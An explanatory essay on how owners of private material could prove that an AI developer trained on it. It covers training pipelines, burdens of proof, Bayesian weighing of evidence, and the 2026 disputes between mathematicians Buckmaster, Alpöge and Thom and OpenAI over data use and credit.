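# Proving whether an AI developer trained on private material: records, tests and the burden of proof

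## What has to be proved, and by whom

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most of that text is public, such as web pages, books and open-source code. Developers also hold text that its owners never published, including chatbot conversations, unfinished drafts, private code and messages, and some of it goes into training. Owners grow suspicious when a model produces something close to their unpublished work, or when a developer announces a result close to one its customers were finishing. OpenAI did the latter in September 2026, while the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were writing up related work with the help of its tools. Whether such suspicions are right depends on how the developer built the model.

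### How user content enters a model

Developers train a model in stages, of which pretraining is by far the largest. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning trains the model on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that it learns to answer requests instead of just continuing the text. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

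Commercial developers publish little about the data used in each stage of training, so the clearest account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a stage on long documents. Fine-tuning uses far less data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, of which 302,406, about one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record them. Anyone can search the released files.

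According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which Codex, its coding tool, works, and by default it does not train on content from business customers. The obvious use for chats is fine-tuning, but they can also enter training earlier. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into midtraining, and nothing technical stops a developer from adding conversations, or synthetic text written from them, to a pretraining corpus.

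Reinforcement learning is a less visible way for private material to influence a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns the users' responses into reward signals and updates all the weights, shipping a new version as often as every five hours. What a user accepts or rejects changes the model even if nobody copies the user's text into a file of examples, so a search of the fine-tuning files for that user's words could find nothing even though the user's data had influenced the model.

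Each training stage also starts from the weights produced by the one before. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) traces this chain for a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Midtraining starts from the weights at step 1,907,359 of pretraining, fine-tuning from the end of midtraining, preference tuning from the last fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the last preference-tuned one. The experimenters saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 200 to 1,000 updates. Anything used in an early stage is therefore part of the training history of every later version, and a developer's assurance about the latest stage does not cover the earlier ones.

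### Four different accusations

"They used my work" can mean that a person at the developer read the material, that the model looked it up while working, that the developer trained the model on it, or that this training affected the disputed result. People in disputes confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. Access logs and testimony can help show whether someone read the material. Records from the tools the model called and the networks it could reach can help show whether the model looked it up. Dataset manifests, which list the files that went into a training run, and the chain of checkpoints can help show whether the developer trained the model on it. Showing that the training affected the result would ideally involve comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that never had the material, but such a model almost never exists.

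Denying one of the four claims mostly leaves the others open. A developer can truthfully say that nobody read a draft it trained on, because data pipelines run without any employee opening a file. A model with no internet connection and no database cannot look anything up, but its weights still hold whatever earlier training left in them. The exception is that if a developer never trained on the material, such training cannot have affected the result. An accuser who shows that a chat went into training must still show that it affected the result, because a single chat or draft among trillions of tokens may leave no usable trace.

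Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its answer to the mathematicians, said it had not accessed the pair's specific user data while pursuing the proof. The company added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. This leaves a gap, because de-identifying data removes names and other identifying details to protect the author's privacy, but leaves the proof itself in the data.

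### The two burdens

The burden of proof in an American civil case has two parts. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special-education case, O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court, distinguished the burden of production, the obligation to come forward with evidence at different points in the proceeding, from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Michigan Courts' guide for judges, *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, adds that the burden of production may shift several times in one trial, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the plaintiff. If a novelist shows the court a model's output that closely follows her unpublished chapter, the developer may have to respond with evidence such as a log or an engineer's testimony. The burden of production then returns to the novelist, who must still convince the court by the end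 of the trial.

The Schaffers' own case was decided both ways, depending on who bore the burden of persuasion. An administrative judge first put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved it to the school district, the same judge found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. A federal appeals court later returned the burden to the party seeking relief, and the Supreme Court affirmed that judgment. O'Connor expected very few cases to end in equipoise, which is plausible for school hearings, where parents may inspect every record about their child. Disputes over training data seem likelier to end that way, or to fail earlier for lack of any evidence, because the documents that would decide them may never reach the court.

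Civil claims must usually be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they must be more likely true than not. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives asked for their employer to be held to a stricter standard, partly because it controlled much of the evidence. The justices unanimously refused, noting that employers also hold "most of the cards" in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies. The employer already bore the burden of proof in that case, so the ruling concerns how much proof is needed, not who must supply it. It suggests that a developer's control of the records will not, by itself, change the standard of proof.

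### What a piece of evidence is worth

"More likely than not" is a statement about probability, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence ought to move a probability. In its odds form the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the developer used the material, judged before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the developer used the material, divided by its probability if the developer did not. Odds above 1 mean that the developer more likely than not used the material.

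Suppose a programmer's private code contains an odd way of sorting records, and a model later suggests the same method to a stranger. The programmer had pasted the code into a chatbot whose developer trains on some conversations, so a neutral observer starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) that the model trained on the code. Suppose also that a model trained on the code would suggest the method 60% of the time, and a model that never had it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 12, which raises the odds to 12/9, or 1.33. The developer then searches its records and finds no trace of the code. How much this lowers the odds depends on how much of the training data the records cover. The last two rows show alternative cases, both assuming that the search misses one item in fifty.

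| Evidence (all figures invented) | Probability if used | Probability if not used | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Model suggests the odd method | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Then: no trace in complete records | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Or: no trace in records of a fifth of the data | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 52% |

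If the developer has complete records of its training data and a search of them does not find the programmer's material, it has almost proved that it did not train on that material. If the records cover only a fifth of the data, the same search result leaves the programmer's claim slightly more likely than not.

The 5% is the figure most open to challenge. If good programmers often come up with the method on their own, a model that never had the code might suggest it 30% of the time. The ratio then drops to 2, and the chance that the programmer is right drops to 18%. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty in proving use from a model's behaviour, because the argument needs an estimate of what the model would have done without the data, and an outsider has no model trained without it to test.

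Developers have sometimes shown that they did not train on particular private material. In January 2025 a customer sued LinkedIn, accusing it of disclosing private messages for AI training, and withdrew the suit nine days later. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that the customer's lawyer said the company "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages". The evidence stayed private, and the customer kept the right to sue again. Still, the opposing lawyer's concession carries more weight than the company's denial, because the lawyer had good reason to look for flaws in the evidence.

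### Who should carry the burden

The accuser must prove a fact when the accused holds almost all the evidence. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) observes that searching a dataset for an exact copy of a work is straightforward in theory. But plaintiffs have difficulty getting access to the dataset, and often cannot know what it contains when they file. Outside court, the accuser's position is weaker still. Wu's *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* notes that a customer who wants to know what happened to one session can ask the provider and then weigh the answer.

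Going to court does not guarantee access to a company's records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in which a court may require some evidence before it orders a company to open its records, but that evidence is in the records. The paper lists seven things that one side typically has and the other lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, the expertise, the computing power and the infrastructure. Its firmest figures come from a related field, software that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants sought the source code of one such program, TrueAllele.

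Several legal scholars would therefore move the burden of proof. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes that courts shift it to the developer or else draw an adverse inference, which means holding missing evidence against the party that could have supplied it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), on models derived from other models that infringed copyright, borrows from section 295 of the US patent statute. Under that section, once the patent holder makes a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer must prove that it used a process other than the patented one. The paper argues that training is likewise a process that only the developer can observe. Both proposals still require an initial showing from the accuser, so neither would oblige a developer to answer a bare suspicion.

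An old principle holds that nobody should have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". O'Connor called it the parents' most plausible argument but rejected it, because the rule has many exceptions and people must often prove matters on which the other side is better informed. She also objected that the parents were asking the Court to presume every school plan invalid until the district showed otherwise. A developer could make the same objection to a rule that presumed every model was trained on private material. Better access to the facts is also only one reason for placing the burden on a party. *Allocation*, a chapter in an evidence textbook, adds policy and rough probability. Most people are sane, for example, so a defendant who pleads insanity has to bring the evidence. With chatbots, probability can favor either side. Training is the default on a personal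 ChatGPT account, so a personal user who suspects it is suspecting something ordinary, while a business user is alleging a departure from the rule.

Cen and colleagues found that developers cite trade secrets, other users' privacy, and cost as reasons for keeping records closed. In one copyright case, OpenAI objected to having to answer nearly 500 million formal requests from news publishers. Cost is a serious objection, since a service with hundreds of millions of users could have to trace its data whenever an output happened to match someone's text. Privacy is a good reason not to hand over everyone's conversations, but a much weaker reason for the developer not to search for one claimant's text itself, especially since, as Cen and colleagues note, OpenAI has trained on user queries. The full training recipe is a valuable trade secret, but saying whether it included a single file reveals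 little of it.

The case for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is also stronger for three of the four accusations. Reading, lookup and training leave records, or would if the developer kept them, and only the developer can produce them. No log shows whether training affected a particular result. A developer required to disprove that effect would often lose simply because no model trained without the material exists for comparison, so there is a fair argument for leaving the burden of proving it with the accuser.

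Courts could also leave the burden of proof where it is and give claimants access to the developer's records. O'Connor's answer to the Schaffers relied heavily on the rights Congress had given parents to see the school's files and to seek an independent evaluation at public expense. A chatbot's customer has no comparable general right under American law, though legislatures can grant one, or move the burden by statute as Congress did for patents. Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could apply without new legislation. The court first asks whether the claimant could prove the case with the evidence they already have, and whether they could prove it with everything the developer has. It continues only if the claimant would fail with the existing evidence but succeed with the developer's. The court then weighs the benefit of the requested access against its risk, and the developer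 may offer a safer substitute that serves the same purpose. A developer that considers its records too sensitive to show in any form could instead let the court draw an adverse inference.

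## The mathematicians' disputes with OpenAI in 2026

Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. For most of a year they worked together on the equations of fluid motion, without the formal involvement of either employer. They relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the most famous problem about those equations. Within days Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, publicly asked whether his conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to an earlier OpenAI result in his own field. Neither Buckmaster nor Thom claims to have proof. OpenAI holds the other relevant evidence, so both had to argue from dates, statements and published papers.

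### Two groups, one set of equations

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer to a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of a moving fluid. It asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official wording allows four answers, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to even out motion. Blowup is harder to prove with no outside force, because the mathematician cannot choose a force that helps cause it.

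Buckmaster and Alpöge built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups under rough forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to construct them under smooth forces, as C and D require. Their progress was slow until August. The table lists their dates beside those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The entries for the exchanges of 3 and 6 September are based on Buckmaster's account.

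| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup with a smooth force for Euler and a related equation | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
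| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing, and offers computing power |
| 5 September | | The model reaches a proof of C and D |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI twice | Finishes checking the proof in Lean |
| 7 September | Post their results, with Buckmaster's account of events | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

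OpenAI ran its model as many agents, copies that work by themselves and exchange messages. It gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some working on A and B and others on C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some tried easier problems, and nearly 100 of them proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to carry the most useful ideas between groups. The Navier–Stokes proof came about 88 hours after the launch.

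### What Buckmaster asked

By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI's description of this work changed while he was on the phone. OpenAI staff first told him that the model had only been given the problem statement. He later learned that a whole team had been involved, had tried easier problems first, and had used an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's published description matches the later version. He also asked when the first prompt had been sent, and eventually learned that it was within the past few days, after the company had heard about the pair's work.

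He then asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it a way to open them, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. Scientific American identifies the person who declined to answer as Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who was on the calls.

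Buckmaster did not treat the silence as an admission. He wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and added that he was accusing nobody. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he has no evidence that OpenAI used the data. His caution was justified, because a person who knew that the drafts had gone into training might dodge the question, but so might a researcher who did not know what was in the training data, and few researchers could answer that from memory. The silence is therefore only slightly more likely if OpenAI used the drafts than if it did not.

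In its post of 8 September, OpenAI made a stronger claim about access, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. On training, it said a contribution from the pair's de-identified data was unlikely but possible. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company told the *New York Times* the following evening that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

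The two sides also disagreed over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off any joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied this and apologised for one remark. The disagreement explains much of the public anger, but it has no bearing on what the model was trained on.

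### Thom and the non-sofic groups

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, a large model it was then testing internally. One was the first group known not to be sofic. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if simpler, finite groups can approximate it in a precise sense, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic.

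The decisive step in that proof drew on earlier work by the mathematician Gábor Kun and on a 2019 paper by Kun and Thom. Thom writes in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026) that he was delighted to see his theorem used but annoyed by the announcement, which claimed that there had been no progress on the problem for a decade. He complained to Bubeck and to Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, and the company changed the wording.

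For months, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been using ChatGPT to discuss the expander matching problem, a question about highly connected networks, and extensions of his work with Kun. In the same email, Thom asked whether those conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke's complete answer on this point was, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

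Thom did not pursue the matter and wrote another paper with Kun on the ideas behind the proof. He reread the reply in September after OpenAI's statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company was now distinguishing direct access to a user's data from training on data derived from it. Thom had asked about both in August, and he could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only direct access. He calls the answer "materially misleading", whether or not it was meant to mislead.

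He wants OpenAI to support its denial by disclosing the privacy and product settings that applied and the relevant datasets and checkpoints, and by explaining what it means by de-identified data derived from usage. He had switched off training on his account on 29 June, but he points out that users cannot audit that setting and that it does not apply to earlier conversations.

The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* presented Thom as the second mathematician in a week to challenge the company over its data. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) stated in its headline that OpenAI had lied to him about training on his private chats, but the article noted that he had not claimed to have proof and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

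Sellke's sentence would be strong evidence for OpenAI if he had searched the training files before writing it, but nobody outside the company knows whether he did. A researcher who knew only that the model could not open users' chats during the run could have written the same sentence in good faith.

### Access and timing

In both disputes OpenAI held the material, which it needed in order to train on it, but access alone does little to show that it did. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, access belongs in the prior odds. These are higher for a personal account, where OpenAI trains by default, than for a business account, where it does not. Buckmaster has said that he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but that does not establish which kind of account he had. The prior odds are higher in Thom's case, at least for chats before 29 June, because he had a training setting to switch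 off.

The overlap between what Thom discussed and what the model proved is also less surprising than it appears. The experts on a technique are the people most likely to discuss it with a chatbot. OpenAI published ten results at once, and many of them will have rested on other people's earlier work. Some of those people will have discussed that work with ChatGPT, whether or not any chats were used in training. The match would be remarkable if Thom had been picked at random from all mathematicians, but he came forward because there was a match.

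The Navier–Stokes search began only 17 days after the pair's breakthrough. OpenAI says the rumour prompted it, and Buckmaster's own account also places the first prompt after word of his work had reached the company. The search would have started on about the same day whether or not the drafts had gone into training, so the short gap, though it looks suspicious, is almost no evidence about training.

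The dates matter more for whether OpenAI could have trained on the August drafts. It began training the new model 13 days after the breakthrough, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the search. That time was short but not impossibly so, since the coding company Cursor feeds its users' reactions back into its model as often as every five hours. Drafts from earlier in the year would have had longer to reach a training set, though they lacked the August results. OpenAI's post does not give the date when it stopped adding user data, which would settle the question.

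### Similar methods

Buckmaster became alarmed when he heard that OpenAI's blowup was forced. He said that almost nobody else he knew of was attacking the prize problem by using a smooth force, and that a model would not arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. If he is right, a model that had learned from his drafts would be much more likely to take the same approach than one that had not.

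OpenAI's account of the search removes most of that argument's weight. It assigned agents to all four versions of the problem, and versions C and D include an outside force. Anyone who works through the official list will try the forced route, even if it is unfashionable among specialists. There is also a public source for the particular construction the agents used. Popular AI points out that OpenAI's paper places its construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster credits the same two men with the basic idea of his own programme. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where published papers are easy to find. Two groups that start from the same papers and aim at the same theorem will tend to use related methods, so a general resemblance is probable whether or not OpenAI used private material.

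A resemblance would be much stronger evidence if it extended to something that neither the published papers nor the mathematics required, such as an arbitrary choice of constants, an unusual order of steps, or a mistake that the pair had made in a draft and later corrected. Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote his account. The proof is now public and he still has his drafts, so he and Alpöge can look for such a match without OpenAI's help.

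The two sides proved different theorems about the Euler equations, which is the best evidence for OpenAI that outsiders can check. Buckmaster and Alpöge's blowup needs an outside force and OpenAI's does not. If the model had relied on their drafts, the easiest result for it to produce would have been a forced blowup like theirs, but it produced a harder result that they had not reached. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the disputed proof has at least one known source that did not come from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Still, a model can learn a technique from one proof and apply it to another, and the Navier–Stokes proof also uses an outside force. The difference between the Euler theorems makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI used the drafts, but doesn't rule it out.

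Thom is suspicious because the model used an approach he had developed with Kun, which few specialists saw as the main way to attack the problem. Most expected a non-sofic group to come from the theory of quantum games, which had already settled two related conjectures. Thom found it odd that the model had such a detailed command of techniques he had just spent months discussing with ChatGPT.

The techniques were in print, and Thom himself writes that the model's use of them is therefore not evidence that his conversations influenced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also supports this point. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told the magazine that the result looked less novel once he had read it as he would a human's paper, and he and his colleagues found that it combined ideas from the existing literature.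 Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained about another of the ten results, on packing balls in spaces of many dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as new.

Miller's complaint, which was about published work, suggests that a model trained on the mathematical literature can find a useful argument in an obscure paper and use it without credit. That would be enough to explain what Thom saw. The unusual route is only slightly more probable if Thom's chats were used in training.

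### The rumour and the size of the search

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work did reach OpenAI as a rumour. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which takes its title from OpenAI's, compares this with computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. Willison asks whether the same has become true of mathematics. A mathematician who knows that a problem has been solved knows that it is worth spending money on, even without any idea of the method.

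The rumour was also wrong. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them and learned that they had solved the forced version of Euler. A message that inaccurate probably contained little mathematics, but OpenAI may have received others. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had been passed to OpenAI. If a message to OpenAI had mentioned a smooth force, that would explain the similar route without any training on private drafts. OpenAI denies that its researchers saw the pair's work by any means, though a person can hear about an approach without seeing the work. The limited similarity in method could therefore come from training on the drafts, a human leak or the published papers.

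The scale of the search makes independent discovery easier to believe, because a search that large can try routes that human specialists neglect. It could plausibly have found the forced construction without any hint from the drafts. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens of text, out of about 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI attempted. If 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars, while Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

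OpenAI cannot give the usual reply, that the model simply tried everything, for the sofic result in Thom's case, because the result was so cheap. According to Scientific American, the company put the total token cost of the ten August results at $2,000. The low cost could mean that the pieces of the result were already close together in published papers, as Fournier-Facio's reading suggests, or that training had brought them closer together. Only the first explanation has public evidence behind it.

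In both disputes, the access, the dates and the similar methods together change a neutral observer's starting odds only a little. Those odds depend mostly on account settings and on how OpenAI selected its training data, and Thom asked the company to disclose both.

### After September

On 11 September Tao (2026), a Fields medallist who had until recently been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics, announced a joint declaration by 25 medallists. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that the signatories saw a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. They worried that mass-produced proofs would crowd out human understanding, and the declaration, as Howlett describes it, did not demand training records. Six days after the declaration, Timothy Gowers, also a medallist, published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields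 medallists’ letter* (2026). In the same week as the declaration, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

On 6 October OpenAI released a repository of more than 700 files with solutions to a number of well-known problems. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called this "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also cited the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, from which, the Association says, OpenAI claims to derive its legitimacy. The group's first recommendation was that frontier AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models.

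If OpenAI had followed such a rule in the summer, neither dispute would have arisen in the same form, because both disputed proofs came from models that customers could not yet use. But the rule would not have helped Thom or Buckmaster find out what those models had learned from. The Association mentioned that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over plagiarism and copyright, but did not connect them to either man. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that either has sued, that an outside auditor has examined OpenAI's training data for their material, or that the company has disclosed the records Thom asked for.

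## The developer's records and what they can show

Thom asked OpenAI for settings, datasets and checkpoints because nobody outside the company can test its denial without them. A developer creates those records at different stages between a chat and a finished model, and some last much longer than others. Suppose a mathematician, Maria Keller, pastes a draft proof into a personal ChatGPT account, with her name and the date at the top, and leaves the training setting on. The table follows her chat through a typical pipeline.

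Help pages and privacy notices, such as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, document most of the early steps. They give almost no detail on how developers turn chats into a model, so the later rows are inferences from general engineering practice. These inferences are fairly safe, because a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run will want to restart it after a crash and find out which data caused a model's faults, and both are hard without records.

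| Step | Usual record | Who holds it, and for how long | Question it can answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product database | The chat, with the account and the time | Developer, until the user deletes it and usually up to 30 days more | What did Keller send, and when? | Documented |
| Eligibility filter | The account type and training setting that applied | Developer, period unpublished | Did the rules allow the chat into training? | Rules documented, log inferred |
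| De-identification | An altered copy, perhaps with a key linking it to the account | Developer; Anthropic keeps its copies for up to five years | Can anyone still connect the copy with Keller? | Copy documented, key inferred |
| Sampling | A list of the chosen chats, or the rule that chose them | Developer, period unpublished | Did the pipeline pick this chat? | Inferred |
| Human review | A summary, ratings and comments, and a log of who opened the chat | Developer and labelling contractor; Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years | Who read it? | Documented |
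| Dataset build | The processing code and the finished files | Developer, period unpublished | In what form did the text survive? | Inferred |
| Manifest | A list of files and their versions | Developer, period unpublished | Which files went into a run? | Inferred |
| Training run | Dated logs, settings and the starting checkpoint | Developer, perhaps also a cloud host | When did training happen, and from which earlier model? | Inferred |
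| Checkpoint | Saved weights | Developer, period unpublished | Which later models descend from this run? | Inferred |

The original chat is the easiest record to match with a complaint because it is still linked to Keller's account and shows when she sent it. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account.

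The filter's result depends on her settings on the day it ran, so a record of her current settings is not enough. A good log would also show which rule admitted the chat. At OpenAI, for example, a thumbs up or down can make the whole conversation available for training even if the user has opted out.

Developers do not necessarily train on every eligible chat. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), four Canadian regulators report that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a subset of its users' conversations. The size of that subset matters to someone like Thom, who discussed one subject for months. If a developer picks one chat in a thousand at random, any single chat has a 0.1% chance of being picked, but a user with 300 chats has a 26% chance that at least one is. A developer that looked for difficult technical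 conversations would be even more likely to pick one of that user's chats. Publishing the sampling rate would let outsiders estimate the prior odds without exposing anyone's data.

Some developers may save only the rule for sampling chats and its random seed, the number that makes a random choice repeatable. Rerunning the rule a year later could then give a different sample, because users will have deleted chats in the meantime.

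### Project Lily

Human review came to wide notice on 14 September 2026, a week after Buckmaster published his account. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and some of the prompts. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read a user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation. They then summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several ChatGPT replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree.

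The dashboard hides usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, outlining what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the chats through a version of Privacy Filter, its model for finding and removing personal details. The company acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

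*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their chats. The company pointed to a help page only after the story came out. OpenAI's current page on consumer data lists improving its models, unless the user has opted out, among the reasons staff and contractors may read chats. Constantin adds that Anthropic also uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

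To protect his sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts, so his report is not evidence that a contractor read Buckmaster's drafts or Thom's chats. It does show a gap in OpenAI's denial, which covered only its researchers and agents. The denial could be true even if a contractor had read part of the proof while rating an anonymous chat.

OpenAI says it logs all access to user content. Such a log could show whether a particular employee had opened Buckmaster's account. It would be less useful for checking a contractor's work if, as seems likely, it records the task but not the user whose content the contractor saw.

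Review also creates a separate copy of a chat. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. If Keller had used Gemini and then deleted her chats, she would have erased the copies linked to her account, but any reviewed copy would have remained, and nobody could have traced it to her.

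### From training files to weights

Once a developer has chosen its chats, its software converts them into training files by stripping out formatting, cutting up long conversations and mixing them with material from other sources. The manifest often gives each file a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A single file may hold thousands of conversations, so Keller cannot tell from the manifest alone whether hers is among them, and somebody has to search the files.

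OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that linking personal information in its training data to the person who requests it can be extremely difficult, because the data has no consistent structure. This is an obstacle when someone with a common name wants to know which of a thousand mentions refer to them. Keller's request is simpler, because she can supply a sentence that nobody else has written, and a program can search for it without knowing who wrote it. Searching for near matches as well would catch copies that the filter had altered slightly. The computing required doesn't seem a good reason to refuse, at least for fine-tuning data. An ordinary computer could search the Olmo 3 recipe's fine-tuning examples in minutes, and a commercial developer has far better machines for a larger set.

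If a search finds the private material in the developer's files, the next step is to link those files to the disputed model. Run logs record the date, the data manifest and the starting checkpoint of each training run, so an engineer can trace a released model back through each earlier stage. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) described each new generation of models as trained from scratch on a new dataset. An old chat would then not carry over through the weights, but it could still be included in the new dataset. Anthropic reserves the right, in its notice on model training, to use the same material at several stages and again in newer models.

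Training files may no longer exist by the time someone asks for them. Anthropic decides how long to keep training material based partly on how long the models trained on it stay in service, and partly on how long it needs the material to reproduce or explain a model's behaviour. A company that follows those criteria should still have the files while people are disputing the model. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners found that OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without finishing a formal retention policy for personal information. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so the finding is a poor guide to what OpenAI kept in 2026.

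### How the trail breaks

Even a complete set of files may not show that text from a chat was used to train a model. Developers remove repeated passages before training, partly because a model is more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. Suppose Keller's co-author pasted the same draft into his own account. The pipeline might keep his copy and discard hers. A search of Keller's account would correctly show that the developer had discarded her chat, even though the same words from his account had been used in training.

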